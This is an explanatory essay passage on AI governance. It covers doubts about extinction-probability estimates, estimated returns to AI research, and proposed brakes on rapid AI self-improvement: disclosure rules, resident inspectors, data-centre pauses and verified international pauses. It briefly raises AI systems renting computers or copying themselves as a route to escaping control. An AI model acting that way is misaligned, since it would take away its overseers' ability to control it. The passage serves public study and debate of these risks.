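Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, and an astronomer can use tested laws of motion to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no tested theory. An expert who puts the chance at 10 per cent is making a personal judgement, and knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone better at that kind of judgement.

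The lack of past cases is a good reason to distrust precise figures, including very low ones such as one in a million, but a weaker reason to ignore the danger. The physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere had no past cases, so they checked each step of the process using assumptions that exaggerated the danger. People can examine the steps of the sudden route in the same way, for instance by testing whether AI systems can rent computers or copy themselves, even if nobody can reliably estimate the overall probability.

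### Who could use the brakes, and how fast

The faster AI improves, the faster a brake must act. Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for *r*, the returns to research. If AI did all AI research, *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A company that then took the full 15 days California allows for a report would make about five months' worth of progress, at today's pace, before filing it.

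The three *r* estimates come from parts of AI research with limited data. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that shortages of computing power or slow training runs might prevent such an acceleration, but they argue that governments need to prepare for it beforehand because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow once it began.

Their first proposal is to require companies to tell governments and outside auditors how much of their AI research is done by AI, how quickly efficiency is improving, and how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. These figures would help outsiders estimate *r*, which they can't do from the published part of METR's assessment of Anthropic. But reporting doesn't slow anything down, and quarterly reports could miss most of a fast acceleration.

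Inspectors who work inside the company would find out sooner. Chan and colleagues compare them with the staff the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at nuclear power plants. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also called for evaluators inside AI companies as part of his case for pacing AI progress. A company can invite evaluators without waiting for a law, but it can also limit what they see and publish, as Anthropic did with METR. Inspectors with legal powers could insist on seeing records. To intervene, they would also need the power to stop a training run, or direct access to someone who has it.

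The fastest brake on the list is pausing particular AI research jobs at a data centre. The data centre's operator could probably do this within minutes, so most of the delay would come from deciding whether to. Stock exchanges avoid that delay by setting a price limit in advance, and a regulator could similarly set a limit on how much a model's abilities may rise in a month. But measures of AI progress are so much less certain than prices that companies and regulators could argue for weeks about whether a model had passed the limit.

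A pause at one company also leaves its competitors free to continue. To slow them all, governments would need an agreement, which could take years to negotiate, and a way to check that everyone was keeping to it. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments", according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. The letter relied on companies agreeing to stop, and they carried on. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways to check first, so that a company or country that pauses can see whether its competitors have paused too.

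These brakes would do little to prevent a gradual loss of control. Pausing AI research does not help a hospital that can no longer work without the AI it already has. To avoid that dependence, a hospital would have to keep staff who can do the work without AI, and let them practise often enough to stay good at it. It could start immediately, but it would have to pay for skills it rarely uses.

People oppose strong restrictions on AI for different reasons. According to oliviahelens in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor believe that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, they think keeping powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those few failed. They would rather make society better at withstanding attacks and accidents. A LessWrong post also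 called *AI is not normal technology* rejects their view that AI is easy to control, but opposes slowing down because rivals of the United States might not do the same.

Verification would address much of the objection about rivals, since a country could make its own pause depend on theirs. It wouldn't address the worry about concentrated power, which Chan and colleagues partly share. They warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow every company except one it favoured. A government could misuse the power to slow AI companies even if no intelligence explosion ever came, so opponents have reason to object to creating that power as well as to using it.
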